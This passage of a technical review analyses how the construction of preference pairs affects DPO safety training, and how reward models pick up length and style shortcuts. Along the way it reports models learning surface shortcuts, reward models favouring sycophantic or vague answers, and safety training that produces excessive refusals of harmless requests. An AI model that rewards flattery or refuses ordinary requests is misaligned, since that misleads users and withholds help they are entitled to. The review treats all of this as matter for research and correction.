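| Best over worst of the model's own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |

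The model's own answers, sorted by a reward model, gave the lowest rate for all six models. The best of the three direct pairings gave rates 29 to 49 points higher. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and reported the same pattern.

The paper singles out stronger models' answers as the worst choice, but the table doesn't support that. The human-preferred answers did just as badly, and they came from Alpaca models, which are much weaker than GPT-4o, so the strength of the other model seems to matter little. There is also no figure for the models before DPO, so direct pairing may have made them less safe or just failed to make them safer.

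### General benchmarks

Wang and colleagues call the problem specific to safety because the same recipes hardly affected general performance. On five tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, each model's average score varied by at most two points between recipes.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the general scores come from separate models, trained on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, so they don't measure what safety training did to general ability. The general benchmarks also mostly have a model pick among given answers, while the safety test evaluates what the model writes, where a change in style or willingness would appear.

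The averages also combine opposite results from different benchmarks. Mistral v0.3 scored lower on MMLU after training on the GPT-4o pairs than after training on UltraFeedback's original pairs (37% versus 47%), but higher on TruthfulQA (50% versus 39%). The harm isn't always limited to safety. In the CLAIR experiments, preferring GPT-4-turbo's answers to Llama's own also lowered scores on factual questions.

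### Why the training loss fell so fast

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model trained on the GPT-4o pairs took a shortcut, learning the surface features that distinguish GPT-4o's writing from its own instead of what makes an answer safe. When they trained on these pairs, the DPO loss dropped to almost zero within a few steps and stayed there. With the model's own answers, the loss started high and declined slowly.

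A slight but consistent shift toward GPT-4o's style would be enough to get the loss that low. A loss of 0.05 requires the chosen answer's implicit reward to lead the rejected answer's by about three points. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 used here, a model can achieve this by making every token of a 300-token chosen answer about 10% more probable.

Fast learning doesn't prove that the model found a shortcut, though. If GPT-4o refused every request and the model complied with every one, the loss would also fall quickly, and the model would have learned to refuse. The high attack success rates make this explanation unlikely.

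DPO on pairs of a model's own answers can also fit the training data perfectly with no benefit. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a 2026 report on a small Brazilian model, describes a case where this training left the model's compliance with harmful requests unchanged.

As further evidence, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. For the GPT-4o pairs, its scores clustered near one for chosen answers and near zero for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. For the model's own answers, the two groups overlapped considerably.

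Explicit reward models also apply a linear layer to a representation of the answer. If a linear classifier can separate the pairs this well, a reward model could probably reach near-perfect accuracy on them even if its scores didn't depend on safety at all. However, Wang and colleagues trained no reward model on these pairs, and they don't specify what representation their classifier reads.

Across all the models and datasets, attack success rates were lowest when the preferred and rejected answers were moderately separable. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts from very separable pairs, while pairs that are very hard to separate contain little information about safety, or contradictory labels. That is plausible, but the recipes also differ in who wrote the answers and whether anyone compared them, so the relationship doesn't show that making a given dataset harder to separate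 would make the model safer.

### The controls for length, format and relevance

To find the shortcut, Wang and colleagues removed three candidate features, one at a time, from the pairs that prefer SafeRLHF's human-preferred answer to the model's own. The starting rate of 51% matches Llama-2-7B's result:

| Version of the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 51% |
| Average lengths matched | 49% |
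| Formatting debris removed | 60% |
| Equal relevance scores only | 53% |

Matching the average lengths of the answers hardly changed the result, though length could plausibly have explained it. On the safety prompts, the model's own answers were much longer than SafeRLHF's, so choosing the shorter answer would often have matched the label. On the UltraFeedback prompts, the model's answers were shorter.

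Neither the formatting control nor the relevance control helped. The formatting control removed list symbols, speaker labels and the stray markers for empty input or output that the models sometimes printed. For the relevance control, GPT-4 scored how closely each answer addressed the prompt, and Wang and colleagues kept only pairs whose two answers scored equally.

With 100 test requests, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of any of the three features. But the gap to explain is 41 points, and an effect large enough to account for most of it would have been hard to miss. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, at least for this model and this recipe.

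The controls don't rule out length as one cue among many. Even when the averages match, the two answers in a pair can differ in length. By the formula for feature accuracy in the previous section, removing one feature doesn't change how predictive the others are. The two sources may also differ in vocabulary, tone and the order of their points, and none of the controls addressed these differences.

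*Style over Substance* (2026) found the same pattern in judged pairs of descriptions of people's emotions. A simple predictor given only the identity of each description's generator scored 65.5, almost as high as a fine-tuned judge with 7 billion parameters (66.5). One given only the descriptions' lengths scored 56.1. Restricting the test to pairs of similar length barely weakened a predictor that used both.

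### Off-policy answers or missing selection

Another possible explanation is that the chosen answers were off-policy. Wang and colleagues favor a version of this, arguing that models learn safety best from answers close to their own.

A comparison in their own table shows that off-policy answers can't be the main problem. SafeRLHF's original pairs have the same chosen answers as the pairs that prefer its human-preferred answer to the model's own, and only the rejected answers differ. Both answers in the original pairs come from other models, so they are further from the model's own writing. Yet training on the original pairs led to attack success rates 27 to 37 points lower.

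Results on general chat don't show a consistent advantage for a model's own answers either. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used one scoring model to label pairs of the model's own answers and pairs of answers from other models. Training on its own answers raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for answers from other models. Zephyr-7B gained more from other models' answers (12.7 points) than from its own (5.6).

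The two remaining explanations are harder to separate. In SafeRLHF's original pairs, related models wrote both answers, so the writer's identity is probably a weaker clue to the label. But people also compared those answers, and direct pairing involves no comparison. After SFT on safety data, a model presumably already refuses some harmful requests. Direct pairing marks those refusals as rejected, so DPO makes them less probable. The model could become less safe this way without learning anything about GPT-4o's style.

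The most helpful experiment would have a reward model pick the better answer from the same two sources. Wang and colleagues describe this experiment but list no results for it. They also don't report how many of the rejected answers were refusals.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that using refusals as rejected answers can make a model refuse much less often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each wrote two answers to harmful prompts, and a judge model chose refusals over compliant answers. When both answers were refusals, as in more than 70% of the pairs, a scoring model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more often, but it lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

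When the two refusals in a pair are very similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one, which can make compliance more likely. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct answers, as measured from the model's hidden representations, prevented the drop. Training on human-labelled answers from many different models also prevented it. A model's own answers are therefore not a safe default. Wang and colleagues probably avoided this failure by sampling several answers and keeping the best and worst.

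### How much the safety test can show

A sample of 100 requests is large enough to establish the main result. At a rate of 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 points, much smaller than the gap between direct pairing and the model's own answers. But the sample is too small to rank the better recipes, because the model's own answers beat the 11-model pool by only two or three points for three of the six models. The difference is clear only for the two Llama models. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

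That ranking also depends on the measure. The paper reports a second rate, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. By this measure, the 11-model pool was safer than the model's own answers for five models and tied for the sixth. The keyword count is cruder because it misses unusual refusals. By keywords, one Mistral model gave harmful answers to 89% of requests, compared with 3% according to GPT-4o. Still, the evidence that a model's own answers are better than a well-filtered pool is much weaker than the evidence against direct pairing, which does badly on both measures.

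The attack success rate, which is based on GPT-4o's scores, reflects willingness to help more than the usefulness of the help. In a printed example, someone asks for a program that breaks into computer systems. Two Llama-2 models trained with direct pairing reply with a vague list of what the program should do, without any code, and GPT-4o gives both the worst possible score. The rate also doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%.

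### Later evidence

There seems to be no full replication with a stronger model's answers on one side. The closest study is *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), which also used 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts and AdvBench. The researchers sampled 50 answers per prompt from the model being trained and picked pairs using two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. Their baseline was SafeRLHF's labelled pairs. Averaged over three runs, 58.1% of Alpaca's answers were harmful (scoring three or more out of five) after training on its own answers, compared with 66.3% after training on SafeRLHF's pairs. The shares were 3.5% and 7.6% for Vicuna, and both were close to zero for Mistral.

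The largest difference, for Alpaca, is evidence that selection matters. Alpaca-7B also wrote the SafeRLHF answers in this experiment, and the model being trained was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. Nearly the same model therefore wrote both sets of pairs, so the improvement probably came from how Zhang and colleagues selected them. Much of the safety also disappeared after further SFT on harmless instructions. The share of harmful answers rose to between 46% and 84% for the three models trained on their own answers, only two to four points below the baselines.

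*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the video company Bilibili, points the other way. It compared two kinds of constructed pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter model. In one, the chosen answer was a human-written refusal and the rejected answer was the model's ordinary one. In the other, the model wrote both answers, with a system prompt telling it to refuse in the chosen one. Training on the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, while training on its own refusals did not. Neither method compared the answers, so the source of the chosen answer seems to have mattered here. But the report gives no figures, and the problem it describes was too much refusal, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found.

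Studies of SFT also report excessive refusal. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found that safety data from external teachers greatly reduced attack success in a model that handles images and text, but made it refuse more harmless requests. The drop in attack success differs from the DPO result, perhaps because SFT only imitates the teacher's answers and doesn't push the model away from its own refusals. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) avoid the external teacher by prompting a reasoning model to refuse and filtering its answers with a separate safety model. They report large safety gains with little loss of reasoning ability.

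The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes building safety training pairs from a Japanese language model's own answers. The developers sample four answers to each safety prompt and have a judge score them from one to five. They keep a pair only if the best answer scores above three and leads the worst by at least one point, which should exclude many pairs in which both answers are equally good refusals.

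## Testing a reward model for length and style, and correcting its data

Most of the experiments so far measure what a model learned by its benchmark scores or its writing. Counterfactual tests, which change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same, measure this more directly.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran such tests for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing too eagerly with the user). For each of 100 questions per feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to increase that feature. In one jargon example, "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis".

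A rewritten answer also picks up the rewriter's habits, so a higher score might not be due to the jargon. To cancel out these habits, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each answer to add the feature, rewrote the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Refined-over-raw pairs lack this safeguard because only the chosen answer has been through the refiner.

The tests covered four reward models, all trained on an open collection of preference pairs called Skywork, and three prompted judges, including GPT-4o. Three people also compared each pair. The models preferred the inflated answer in more than 60% of cases, and their preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4%. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's preference and −0.12 with people's.

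Some of these preferences are not faults, because people share them. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. Part of the 39.4% is also noise, because three people can easily split either way on two similar answers.

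The training data may be one source of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, so the reward models may have amplified a small imbalance, much as DPO did with section headers. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these labels as human choices, but the collection includes OffsetBias, whose labels come from a recipe. They did not audit a reward model trained only on constructed pairs.

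### Benchmarks that set style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar principle. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer. In chat, the incorrect answer contains a planted factual error that people checked. In maths and code, known solutions and unit tests determine which answer is correct. GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting.

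Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them, the Easy ones, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the three Normal ones the styles match, and in the three Hard ones the incorrect answer is the more elaborate. The table shows accuracies in percent for two invented scorers and two real ones:

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
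|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: always picks the more elaborate style | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Invented: right about substance 70% of the time, ignores style | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| The same, with reweighted training pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

The real scores come from *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026). They estimated how giving each Skywork training pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then retrained the model with weights chosen to make it better on Hard and worse on Easy. The average score hardly changed, but the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The 14-point drop on Easy is mostly the loss of help from style, since the model now does about as well there as when the styles match.

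This method weights the training data using the same benchmark that then measures the result. On RewardBench 2, which was not used to choose the weights, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The reweighted model also became much worse at preferring a helpful answer when a harmless question sounds alarming. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small class of training pairs.

RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from new human prompts. Its main use here is to check that a correction hasn't damaged general accuracy, because it doesn't vary style systematically. Most of its questions have four answers, only one of them right, so random guessing scores 25% on these. One small judge in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) scores 78.7% on RewardBench and 56.5% on RewardBench 2.

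In 2024 the Skywork reward model, among the best then available, averaged 70.1% on RM-Bench and only 46.6% on the Hard comparisons. Averages have risen a lot since, as these results from *Skill-RM* (2026) show:

| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| Skill-RM, built on Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 |
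| Skill-RM, built on Qwen3.5-122B | 82.9 | 84.2 |

An RM-Bench average of 92.8% limits how large a model's style bias can be, because Hard accuracy must be at least 78% even if the Easy and Normal scores are perfect. The second Skywork generation was trained on 26 million curated pairs. The Gemma model in the previous table was trained on the first collection and still scores below chance on Hard, so strong style bias now depends mostly on the training data.

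Liu and colleagues also found that the implicit rewards of DPO models did better on RM-Bench than comparable explicit reward models. Razin and colleagues found the same for maths and code, which make up half of the RM-Bench average.

One of the two answers in every RM-Bench pair is wrong or inappropriate, so the benchmark cannot show whether a reward model rewards useful detail when both answers are correct. A high score also doesn't guarantee that training with the reward model will produce a good language model. Liu and colleagues report that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with the quality of the trained language models, but *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites another benchmark, RMB, on which ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted that quality only weakly.

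### How much of DPO's gain survives length matching

When the question is how well a trained language model writes, one can match lengths before the comparison. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. They then compared a model's answer with the reference in the same range. With this method they tested Tülu 2, an earlier generation of the Tülu models, before and after DPO on judged pairs. The gains are in percentage points of win rate:

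| Model | Gain, ordinary AlpacaEval | Gain, lengths matched | Share that survives | Share on the Bradley-Terry scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.73 | 3.20 | 68% | 53% |
| 13B | 6.47 | 5.10 | 79% | 56% |
| 70B | 8.33 | 6.96 | 84% | 67% |

The last column converts the win rates into differences in Bradley-Terry score. The models start from higher win rates when lengths match, and a percentage point there corresponds to a smaller difference in score. The 7B model's rise from 3.6% to 8.3% on ordinary AlpacaEval is therefore a bigger improvement than the 4.7 points suggest. Between half and five sixths of DPO's gain is unrelated to length, depending on the model and on whether the gain is measured in win rate or score. Responses compared within a 200-word range can still differ somewhat in length.

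Hu and colleagues argue that the standard length-controlled win rate is unreliable, because it was 35.2% for GPT-4's concise answers when people preferred them to the usual reference only 10.8% of the time. This comparison is unfair because the correction estimates the win rate at equal lengths, and when the lengths matched, people preferred the concise answers 29.6% of the time. Compared with length-matched human preferences, the correction was off by about six points for concise answers, two for detailed ones and ten for answers to the paper's quality-enhancing prompt. Errors of this size cast doubt on small differences between methods, but not on the larger ones.

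They also scored GPT-4's concise, normal and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. These scores alone can't distinguish length bias from a reasonable preference for more informative answers.

### Adding answers from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, try to remove artifacts without having to name them. A bold heading looks the same whatever the question was, whereas a good answer is good only for its own question. So they add pairs in which one or both answers belong to a different prompt, and label them by three rules:

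1. If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stays.
2. If only one answer belongs to the prompt, that answer wins, even if it was the rejected one in its original pair.
3. If neither answer belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie, and the model should give each answer a 50% chance of winning.

If a prompt asks how to descale a kettle, a plain answer about vinegar is now labeled better than a well-formatted answer about tax returns. Two answers borrowed from other prompts are labeled a tie, even if only one has headings. Most of the added pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

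The new data raised a Gemma 2 9B reward model's RewardBench average from 80.6% to 84.2%. When the model picked the best of 64 answers, its picks averaged 1,770 characters, down from 2,992, and their length-controlled win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. Leaving out the ties made little difference in a separate DPO test, so most of the benefit seems to come from the second rule.

Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers. They trained an ordinary reward model and a corrected one on this data, and the ordinary one favoured answers with that opening more strongly.

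The planted opening is the closest they came to constructed pairs, since their data consists mostly of judged pairs and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. In a refined-over-raw dataset, the artifact could be present in nearly every pair. The method has a loophole in that case, because a reward model could satisfy all three rules by first checking whether each answer fits the prompt and, if both do, preferring the one in the refiner's style. Their proof that the added pairs remove artifacts doesn't cover this strategy, because the proof assumes a single artifact signal that doesn't depend on the prompt.

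The method should preserve useful detail better than a length penalty does, because a missing step in an answer about kettles still matters when the question is about kettles. But it lowered accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning section from 94.6% to 90.6%.

### A length term in the DPO loss

Park and colleagues, who found that DPO doubled the length of answers, also proposed a remedy. They subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the language model is supposed to maximise, and then repeat the DPO derivation. The result is the ordinary DPO loss with one extra term:

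$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_c-r_r+\alpha|y_c|-\alpha|y_r|\big)\big]$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the implicit rewards of the two answers, and $|y_c|$ and $|y_r|$ are their lengths in tokens. A longer chosen answer increases the sum. This penalizes length because the length difference already accounts for part of the preference, so the model has less left to learn from the pair. With $\alpha=0.01$, if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the loss starts at 0.31, compared with 0.69 in ordinary DPO. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the loss starts at 1.31, and the pair's gradient initially gets 2.7 times as much weight as when the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer.

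On human-judged dialogues and summaries, the term kept answers much closer in length to the SFT model's. Against ordinary DPO runs with answers of similar length, the win rate was nearly 20% higher for dialogues and nearly 15% higher for summaries.

Park and colleagues also examined whether the implicit reward correlated with length. It had little or no correlation on answers from the preference dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the DPO model wrote. Testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset would therefore have missed the bias almost entirely, which is a good reason to test a scorer on the kind of text it will score after training.

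They did not try the term on constructed pairs. There, a refinement 300 tokens longer than the draft would start with a loss of 0.05 at the same $\alpha$, so the model would learn almost nothing from it. That may be fine if the 300 tokens are padding, but not if they contain a step that the draft left out. Olmo 3's length filter and Meta-Rewarding's rule for choosing short answers share this weakness because they also rely only on the number of tokens or characters.

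### Added pairs that separate length from content

A more selective approach is to find the pairs where length seems to decide the preference and add corrected versions of them. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, do this in four steps:

1. They start with pairs in which the preferred answer, A, is clearly longer than the other answer, B.
2. GPT-4o-mini changes the length of one answer to match the other while keeping its meaning, for example by cutting repetition from A or adding filler to B.
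3. A reward model compares the answers again. If more than half of the length-matched versions reverse its preference, the pair counts as length-biased.
4. For each biased pair, they add the length-matched versions with the reversed label, so that B now beats the shortened A. They also add pairs in which A beats a version of itself with worse content and about the same length.

The third step flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%. The rate for the whole dataset would be lower, because the longer answer had won in all 49,861 pairs.

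Kim and colleagues tested the correction on human-judged pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. An existing reward model got 24.9% of these right, and after full training on the new pairs it got 49.3%. That removes the preference for length, but it is also about what random guessing would score. They conclude that the correction preserves general performance, but there was hardly any to preserve. The corrected model scored 50.6% on RewardBench, where chance is 50%, and 27.6% on RewardBench 2, where chance is 25%.

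Reinforcement learning gave more encouraging results. A 3-billion-parameter language model trained with the corrected reward model won 32.6% of comparisons with Llama-2-7B-chat, against 28.5% with the uncorrected one, and its answers were little more than half as long. Brevity alone can't explain the higher win rate, because a model trained with ODIN, an earlier method that splits the reward into a quality part and a length part, wrote even shorter answers and won only 11.3%.

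The second step can remove useful detail. If GPT-4o-mini cuts something the reader needs, the shortened A is worse than B, and the procedure misclassifies a sound preference as length bias. A classifier screened the rewrites for changes in meaning but removed well under 1% of them, so either the rewrites were extremely good or the screening was lenient. Kim and colleagues started from general preference datasets and did not separately test refined-over-raw pairs.

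Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar method for their five features. If neither answer in a pair had a feature, they had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer and then trained the reward model on the new pair. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models' preference for lists had already matched people's, so training against lists made the models undervalue a feature readers wanted.

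In these new pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer, so a reward model could also lower its loss by learning to give lower scores to text rewritten by GPT-4o. Rewriting both answers, as in the audit, would prevent this.

### Training on ties

A tie teaches a model to ignore a feature without teaching it to dislike the feature. The two answers are equally good but differ in something irrelevant, and each counts as the winner half the time. If the model scores one answer higher by a margin $m$, the average loss is

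$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest when $m$ is zero. A tie on which the model is already indifferent teaches it nothing.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to save computation. They train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs, then measure its implicit reward margin on every available tie and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They prove that this is the best way to choose ties using only the margins, for a simple class of models and under assumptions about how the ties are distributed, as long as the ties have little total weight in training.

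They tested the method by adding misleading features to the training data and reversing them in the test. In one task, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recommends one of two hotels. Irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, usually favour the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In the other task, the safe answer to a prompt is always preferred, and in training it usually contains more of a certain emoji. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

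The emoji task resembles a constructed dataset with one known artifact, but a program can delete emojis without changing the content. Refined answers can't be edited as cleanly, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties for natural data. Their selection rule could make the problem worse. Suppose someone shortens a refined answer and labels the two versions equal, not realizing that the cut removed a needed warning. A good model will score the full version higher, so this false tie will have a large margin and the rule will tend to select it, which teaches the model that the warning doesn't matter.

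### When a model ignores an artifact

All these corrections assume that the model uses the artifact. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, checked that assumption for multiple-choice questions in which the correct option is text from a real document and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model could in principle learn to pick whichever option looks human-written.

Xin first trained a classifier on five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words. Its AUROC was 0.562, slightly better than guessing. Xin then used reinforcement learning to train two small language models, one on the original questions and a control on the same questions after a model had paraphrased or restyled every option. In the decisive test, all options were paraphrased except one wrong option, which kept the original look of a machine-written option. Swapping in that option lowered accuracy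 by 2.1 points for the model trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the control, so the test showed no sign that the original data had taught the shortcut.

This is weak evidence that models ignore artifacts in general. The signal was faint, training lasted only 60 steps, and each model had a single run. Both models scored between 19% and 24% on the paraphrased questions, where guessing gives 25%, so they had learned little. The experiment also didn't use a reward model.

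Classifiers like those in Curci and colleagues' study and *More is Less* can tell chosen from rejected answers, but this doesn't show whether the trained model relies on the difference. Testing that requires changing the artifact and checking whether the model's choice changes with it.

### A test for refined-over-raw pairs

No published study seems to have trained an explicit reward model on refined-over-raw pairs and then run such a test on it. It would not be expensive. One would train two reward models on the same answers, the first with the recipe's labels and the second with labels from people or a strong judge. Both would then score five groups of new pairs. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that four idealised scorers would reach:

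| Test pairs | Judges quality | Prefers longer | Prefers shorter | Prefers the refiner's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined and raw answers of equal length, where people preferred the raw one | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A raw answer and the same answer with padding | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| A refinement cut to less than the raw answer's length, with its correction kept | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two raw answers from one model, where people preferred the shorter | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
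| Two raw answers from one model, where people preferred the longer | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

No two columns are the same, so the pattern of failures shows which shortcut a reward model learned. A real reward model would probably combine several shortcuts, and comparing it with the second model would show how much of that combination comes from the recipe's labels.

The padding in the second group has to be useless, such as a restatement of the question or a remark about how important the topic is. The same editor should rewrite both versions, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit, so that traces of editing cancel out. In the third group, people should confirm that the shortened refinement is still better than the raw answer, and the cuts should not change the remaining wording. The last group tests for overcorrection, since a reward model that has learned to favor short answers would pass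 the padding test perfectly but fail this one.

With 400 pairs in a group, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about five points. The first group takes the most work to collect. If refinement improves 80% of answers, people would have to compare about 2,000 pairs of equal length to find 400 in which the raw answer is better.

The last step should cover the kind of text on which Park and colleagues found the hidden length bias. The reward model picks the best of 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts. Comparing these picks with random answers shows whether they are longer, have more list items or contain more of the phrases the refiner often uses. For DPO, the same five groups can test the implicit reward, but the last step should use answers written by the trained model.

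The results would also help in choosing a correction. If the reward model fails mainly on padding and on short refinements, a length term or length-matched pairs may be enough. If it fails only on the first group, controlling length won't help. The refiner's style would then have to appear in both answers of each training pair, which could be done by having the refiner also rewrite the rejected answer without fixing its mistakes.
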